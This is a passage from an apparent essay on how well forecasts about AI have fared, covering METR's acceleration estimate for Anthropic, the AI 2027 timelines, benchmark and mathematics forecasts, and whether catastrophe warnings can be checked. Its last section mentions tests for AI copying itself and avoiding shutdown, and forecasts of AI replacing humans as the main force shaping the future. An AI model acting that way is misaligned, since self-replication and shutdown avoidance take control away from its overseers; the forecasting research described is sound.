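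Quoting independent experts solves only part of the problem when companies control the evidence. In November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, citing METR, an independent group. But METR got its data from Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers could not check most of the reasons for them. Its estimate also ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, which is much less precise than "twice as quickly" suggests.

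### How *AI 2027* became a prediction for 2027

Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as the date its authors expected. These were the authors' median dates for AGI, which they define roughly as AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work:

| | January 2024, when they began writing | April 2025, when they published | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
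| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | January 2035 |

2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the project started but no longer when the scenario appeared, and it was never Lifland's. The authors kept the year partly because changing it would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. They also thought 2027 was the single most likely year, which is compatible with a later median.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% in 2027, 18% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is late 2028, and there is a 66% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, the 34% chance the forecaster gave to arrival by then will earn a Brier score of 0.12, while a forecaster who had been certain of 2027 would score 1.

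According to the AI Futures Project, newspapers made three kinds of mistake when they reported on the authors' new forecasts:

- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of reaching some milestone in 2027.
- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old most likely year with a new figure of a different kind, such as a median.
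- The same four newspapers took the dates on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, when they came from Lifland's settings.

The second mistake exaggerated how far the authors had retreated. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but someone who compares his new median with 2027 will think it moved by about three and a half. *Inc* wrote that an expert who had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" was now changing his timeline.

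The authors are partly to blame. They stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario, but they admit that they did not display their old medians prominently. A title with a year in it, like a pundit's crisp answer, is also easy to remember and repeat. One defender of the title argued that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, but the title attracted much of this attention by suggesting a firmer forecast than the authors had made.

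The newspapers' impression that the prediction had failed did not last long either. By November 2026, Mowshowitz was using METR's results to argue that AI research was speeding up several months earlier than in the scenario.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 about its new model, states in a heading the finding that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

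The two statements sound contradictory, but they are about different things:

| | October report | November interview |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | The pace of AI research as a whole | The lab's recent gains and release schedule |
| What AI contributes | It automates some parts of the work, with humans still involved | It helps to design, train and debug new models |
| Models it could cover | Argon | Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |

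AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up the whole process much. According to figures from the October report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Suppose that writing code takes up 20% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it five times as fast. The project then takes 84% as long as before, so research speeds up by only 19%. The other work, such as waiting for training runs to finish, still takes as long as it did.

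AI could also be a major factor in progress that is not accelerating. Suppose new advances are getting harder to find, so that without AI a lab's annual progress would fall from ten points to seven on some index. If AI adds three points, the lab will advance at the same rate as before, and AI will account for 30% of its progress.

Things may also have changed between the two statements. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, and Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release several versions of largely the same model.

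The statements are hardest to reconcile on Argon. The technology site Decrypt reported in October that Argon had scored above Google's long-run trend, and that Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant to include Argon among the recent gains, he gave a different main explanation for the same result. Both explanations could be true, because a result can have several major causes, but the two statements leave readers with very different impressions.

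Each emphasis suits its setting. A safety report is more reassuring if AI is not yet speeding up its own development. An interview in a financial newspaper is a chance to show that the lab is among the leaders in AI, and Google had reason to want that because some of its staff had told Axios in July that they felt a step behind their competitors. These motives don't show that either statement is false. Google could settle most of the question by publishing the later models' scores on the same index, with an estimate of how much of the improvement came from AI.

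The phrase "recursive self-improvement" makes the confusion worse because it can suggest a runaway process in which each AI builds a better one without help. But Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of saying that the process runs on its own, and that he promised to keep humans in charge of it. Experts disagree about how to interpret even well-understood uses of AI in research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, says that some observers see these uses as a step towards fully automated research, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

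### Where AI speakers differ from pundits

Company heads can help make their own forecasts come true, which pundits predicting an election can rarely do. If Kavukcuoglu expects AI to do more of the research at Google DeepMind, he can assign people and computing power to that goal, and the company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Success would show that he could carry out a plan, not that he is good at predicting events outside his control.

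People who warn of disasters usually hope their warnings will help prevent them. Suppose a campaigner correctly gives each of several possible accidents a 30% chance, and governments respond with precautions that cut the chance to 10%. Her expected Brier score is then 0.13, where lower is better. A sceptic who dismissed the warnings and said 10% all along can expect 0.09, although he was wrong about the risk without precautions. A fair judge would score her forecast against what would have happened if governments had done nothing, but nobody can observe that once they have acted.

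AI companies also know important things that the public does not. Tetlock found that political experts were barely more accurate than attentive newspaper readers, so an audience loses little by discounting a pundit's claim to special insight. People inside AI companies, however, use unreleased models, and some of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic appears only when METR includes those models. Mowshowitz complains that insiders had said for some time that their private information was alarming, and that people who discounted this were then surprised by METR's findings.

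Outsiders still can't tell which insiders to believe. A company can withhold evidence because publishing it would help competitors, embarrass the company, or both. Access to the evidence doesn't settle everything either. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

Some people in AI ask for limits on their own industry, something pundits seldom do. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

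If that is right, a company can sincerely want every company to slow down and still speed up itself, because stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. The fact that Anthropic sped up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that he is insincere. But a company that wants to protect its lead might behave the same way. Its reaction to specific rules would be more informative, especially rules that would burden it more than its rivals.

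## How predictions about AI have turned out

Later events can sometimes show whether a claim about AI was too bold or too timid, but the forecaster's motives can't. Enough time has passed to check many forecasts about AI. Forecasters have been both too bold and too timid, depending partly on whether they were predicting what AI could do, how much people would use and pay for it, or how society would react.

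### Scores on tests

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The first 38 questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with AI's results on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. These are the probabilities each group gave to the results that AI went on to achieve:

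| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving 2.3% to something that happens earns a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. But advances in language models improved all four AI results together, so the four misses are not separate pieces of evidence. The superforecasters' probabilities implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four results if they were independent, but the chance could have been as high as 2.3% if one advance caused them all.

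The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where they also expected faster progress. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

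Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, much like the experts in Tetlock's study. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the rule.

People had also changed their minds about AI before the results came in. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was that an AI anyone could download would win Olympiad gold in July 2026, which was a harder condition than the tournament's. A forecaster who gave a 2% chance in 2022 and 60% two years later was wrong at first but did learn.

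Forecasters did better over a single year. For a survey about 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that wrote up the results with the survey's organisers, describes the respondents as mostly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress. The starting scores below include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened.

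| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Best score by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

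Two of these forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny, so they were predicting what companies would disclose as well as what the models could do.

The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), progress on the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, but it published every prediction with its result.

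The grade on one of their measures depended heavily on which version of the forecast was used for comparison. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory in the authors' own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

Events in 2026 fit the scenario better. In the scenario, an AI able to find serious software flaws on its own appears in early 2027, and Anthropic reported one about a year before that. Kokotajlo also moved his median date for AI that can automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The 65% figure describes 2025 and is a poor summary of how the scenario has done since.

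### Mathematics in 2026

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who often criticised AI hype, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The models would get no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt would be the judge. He risked $750 to win $250, which was a good bet only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding.

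In February 2026 Daniel Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet", in a statement excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI announced new results on ten open problems. No model had yet met the bet's terms, but he expected one to very soon.

Litt explained his mistake in an interview for Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, so it would need the whole range of a mathematician's skills. In fact the models still lacked many of those skills, but made up for them with superhuman ability in others. Litt conceded three and a half years early, which few public forecasters would have done. Tetlock's experts often insisted that they had almost been right.

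The results that followed surprised nearly everyone. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2026 six were still open. On 8 September that year, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

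Days before the second announcement, the median Metaculus forecast for a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus median had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many people leave old forecasts on the site, so forecasters in November probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

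History gave some support to late dates. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* finds that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of those still open today would remain open a century from now. The chance of a proof within n years is then

1 − 2^(−n/100)

The historical rate gives a 0.7% chance for one year and about 6% for the eight and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2034. In June 2026, forecasters on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, gave AI a 42% chance of resolving the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. Their estimate was already far above the historical rate, but it was still too low.

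A few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis sooner. According to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, the founders of Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, talked in 2024 of solving a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. They had a product to promote, but their forecast was still closer than most. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked him whether a proof was "still several more years" away. He answered that nobody could be sure of such things any more. A commenter on his blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the question by the end of 2027, though one correct prediction is little evidence of skill.

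Some statements from August look worse than they were. Just after Claude improved a related result, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) stated that the company did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard agreed, saying in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Maynard and Anthropic may well have been right about those techniques, because Alpöge traces the November proof to a different line of work, which began with a result OpenAI announced in October.

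### What the forecasting pages recorded

Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to grade than median dates, and several from before the proofs survive. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* covered solutions by anyone. Two other Metaculus questions were about AI. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) had no early deadline, while *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) had a deadline of July 2025.

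Manifold let people bet on a long list of conjectures in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* or on a single company in *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. The forecast-collecting websites Coinrithm and Accrue preserve Manifold's June 2026 figures for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. In the scores below, proofs found by people working with AI count as solutions by AI, although the sites' official rulings may be stricter.

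| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Millennium problem solved before 2028 (by January 2025) | 58% | Yes | 0.18 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem (November 2025) | 38% | Yes | 0.38 |
| AI solves one of 129 conjectures before 2027 (April 2026) | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 (April 2026) | 3% | No | 0.0009 |
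| Navier–Stokes solved by 2030 (June 2026) | 27% | Yes | 0.53 |
| AI resolves the Riemann hypothesis before 2035 (June 2026) | 42% | Yes | 0.34 |

The average score is 0.28, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The crowd that gave 58% in or before January 2025 did better than most of the later ones, perhaps because its question counted a solution by any solver to any of six problems. These scores depend largely on two proofs, so they are much weaker evidence than seven independent tests would be.

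The two best scores come from forecasts that something would not happen, and one of them is little evidence of foresight. The people who gave OpenAI a 3% chance were right because Anthropic found a proof first. Someone who thought a proof in 2026 was almost impossible would have scored just as well on that question as someone who expected Anthropic to find one.

A question's wording can also delay the grading of predictions. In February 2026 Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 75% chance of no proof. Its rules require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, which could take a long time for a proof with over 17 million lines of computer code. It also has separate options for a proof by an AI model (3%) and one by people and AI together (20%), so a trader who correctly expected a proof could still pick the wrong option.

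At least one forecast date moved later despite progress in AI. In January 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median of December 2033 for a published AI solution to a Millennium problem. By that November, after AI had won Olympiad gold, the median had moved to June 2035. The question had only 14 forecasters in January and 20 in November, so a few newcomers could account for the change. In July 2025, a larger group on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had settled on a similar date, March 2034.

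After the Riemann proof, some forecasters may have overcorrected. The most famous problem left was P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week, traders on a real-money market raised their estimate of the chance of an answer before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction.

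### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

Forecasters can predict AI's capabilities correctly and still misjudge how much people will pay for it. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, even though these forecasters were already more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

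Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster in effect expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. From $6.4 billion, that growth would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around two fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from the median forecaster underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

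*AI 2027* was more accurate about money than about software tests. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, but that didn't happen until October. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, was too cautious in predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

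The AI Digest forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. They predicted that by the end of 2025, 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Some who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what someone would get by saying 50% each time. The worst miss was on weapons, where many people had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training.

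These ratings depend on a company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. The survey had a fourth question, about AI's power to persuade people, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question has no answer.

### Well-known statements

Most people encounter AI forecasts as single remarks by famous people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 such forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. These verdicts are often less clear than they look because of how the original forecasts were worded.

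In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, and there is still a shortage. But Hinton's forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and radiologists could keep their jobs even if AI read scans better. Grading his forecast properly would mean comparing AI with radiologists across their whole range of work. His advice was still bad, because following it would have made the shortage worse.

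Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss, even with the deadline extended to the end of that year. He did not say whose code he meant, and the share written by AI varies a great deal between AI companies and everyone else. Even at Google DeepMind, AI wrote only a little over 75% of production code by October 2026.

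Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. The Ledger records this forecast as another miss. By 2025 AI knew more facts than anyone alive but still failed at simple computer tasks, so the forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading.

Two graders gave opposite verdicts on much the same prediction about AI in 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. The "may" makes this hard to refute, but the Ledger marks it as a miss. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs in 2025 would work more like employees, and its authors graded this as fairly accurate. They pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025.

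The Ledger's only hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with his fellow AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Both men thought this was unlikely. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. At those figures their Brier scores would be 0.71 and 0.85, so Yudkowsky was closer.

Sceptics have made fewer clear forecasts that can be graded. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to prove it 26 months later. Marcus's objection implied that this was very unlikely any time soon, but it included no probability or date, so it can't be scored even though it looks badly mistaken.

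### How the choice of claims affects the tally

The Ledger's 20% hit rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the Ledger sets out to record the "loudest" ones. These are often extreme, and extreme forecasts usually fail. Deadlines also affect the rate. Three of the four misses were about 2025, and forecasts that come due early tend to be those that expected the fastest progress. More cautious ones, such as Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, have not come due yet.

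A different choice of claims can give the opposite impression. Suppose ten optimists each name a different problem that AI will solve by 2030, and ten sceptics each deny one of these forecasts. If AI has solved three of the problems by the end of 2026, the optimists lead three to zero. The sceptics will have been right more often if the other seven stay unsolved, but nobody can score those forecasts until 2030. This is a reason for caution in judging forecasters by mathematics in 2026, where early successes have settled long-range forecasts in the optimists' favour.

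Grading everything a forecaster predicted avoids some of these problems. The State of AI Report ends each edition with checkable predictions and grades them in the next. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 graded predictions (48%) were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting each partly right prediction as half a hit raises the success rate to 57%. The latest batch had the lowest share of full hits, with two out of ten, but another five were partly right.

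The report grades its own predictions. It gives no probabilities for them, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. It says, reasonably, that many of the predictions were of unusual events, such as a particular takeover falling through, so 48% may be better than it sounds.

Many of their wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That did not happen, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. With half credit for partly correct predictions, they scored 75% on AI companies' products and behaviour and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though they made only four predictions in each of the last two categories.

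Even with a fixed list of predictions, the grader has to decide how to combine the results. *AI 2027* made 15 measurable predictions about 2025, seven of them about computing power, where progress mostly kept up with the forecast. The mean of all 15 puts progress at 75% of the predicted pace, and the median puts it at 84%. The authors instead averaged by category and got about 65%, the least flattering of the three figures. Their reason, to keep computing power from dominating the result, was sound.

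### Short-run accuracy and views of the long run

So far, the people who forecast AI best over a few years don't agree about where it is heading. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-run risks to humanity. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later.

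People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AI able to do everything people can is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Eli Lifland, who gives benchmarks more weight, expects it much sooner. Both could correctly forecast the same score for the end of the year despite this disagreement.

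The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise it will hardly change anyone's mind, because it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

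## Whether warnings of an AI catastrophe can be checked

Anyone can check forecasts of test scores and mathematical proofs within a few years by looking up the result. Nobody can do the same for a warning that AI will wipe out humanity. Extinction can happen only once, so no forecaster can build a record of predicting it. Most estimates also put the chance of it in any given year low, and if it did happen, nobody would be left to credit the people who warned of it.

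### What quiet years reveal

Suppose that one person gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance over the next 75 years and another gives it 1%. If the yearly risk never changes, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is

(1 − r)^(n/75)

where r is the risk over the whole period. The last column below is for a listener who starts out thinking that the two people are equally likely to be right.

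| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this if the risk is 10% | Chance of this if the risk is 1% | Listener's confidence in the 1% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 50.3% |
| 25 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 50.8% |
| 75 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 52.4% |

A listener learns almost nothing about whether a warning was accurate from ten years without a catastrophe, and very little from 75. A Brier score would not help, because after 75 such years a forecaster who had said 0% would have the best score, however large the risk had really been.

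The timing of the danger makes some difference. The first person might assign nine of her ten percentage points of risk to the next decade, because she expects AI to overtake people then. Ten years without a catastrophe would then raise the listener's confidence in the 1% estimate to 52%. That is still a small change, because even the first person thought the decade would probably pass without one.

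### The case against using these probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no similar past events or reliable theory to work from, so they have to guess.

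Forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that it cannot base one on guesses like these.

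They also argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't help us check such a warning. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second also knows the true probabilities but never reports one below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

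The estimate of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 would be enough with the Brier score. Only the 1,000 or so questions about events with a true probability below 1% would matter, since the two forecasters agree on the rest. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of rare events by asking both forecasters the same 1,000 or so questions about such events. But that is about ten times as many questions as each of Tetlock's experts answered, and someone who judges rare coups and bankruptcies well might still be wrong about AI.

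Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates. A forecaster torn equally between 0.01% and 1% gets her best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure. That average is the right number for weighing costs and benefits, but readers may mistake it for a settled opinion.

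They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. But a principle about who has to justify a policy can't show that the risk is low. They also write that anyone who must rely on one group's numbers should use the superforecasters'. Those superforecasters have since predicted AI's test results less accurately than the domain experts did, though that is weak evidence about who is right on long-run risk.

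### Why declining to give a number is also a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the evidence on AI is too thin to support costly policies. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends them in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone already makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk "negligible". A number at least makes the disagreement clear. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. Their later *AI as Normal Technology* also avoids probabilities but argues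 that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

A government has to choose a policy even if nobody gives it a probability of disaster. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. An adviser who puts the chance at 1% and another who puts it at 10% can both support the measure without settling their disagreement.

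If the measure costs $20 billion, the threshold rises to 4%, and the two advisers will disagree about adopting the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and people can support those without estimating a probability. The dispute over probabilities matters mainly for expensive policies, such as halting AI development, where neither adviser can cite a record showing who is right.

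Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts how much of their estimate is ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports a star with a strength of 1/6, which he calls Belief. Up to four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If someone insists on a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

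An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% chance may likewise have strong evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe and the rest to safety, or almost no evidence, split in the same proportion. In the second case, a government might do better to fund research first. But Lohn's method doesn't make the warning any easier to check, because almost any outcome is compatible with a low Belief and a high Plausibility.

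### Questions about earlier warning signs

Forecasters can ask what would probably come before an AI catastrophe instead of waiting for one. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another person who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack that relied on AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The other person gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise his estimate only to 10.2%.

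The sceptic's numbers can't all be right. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that her estimate will rise to one in a thousand. This alone should make her present estimate at least one in 100,000, ten times the figure she gave. By the same rule, the worried person should put the chance of catastrophe at about 9.2% if the attack never comes. Asking about warning signs can therefore expose inconsistent views long before anyone knows the outcome.

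In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for signs that would bring the views of two opposed groups closer together. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, so their estimates do not represent AI experts in general. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

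The participants learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but few of them changed their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or the collapse of civilisation) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Scholars who join such collaborations sometimes do change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

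One of the best early tests the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

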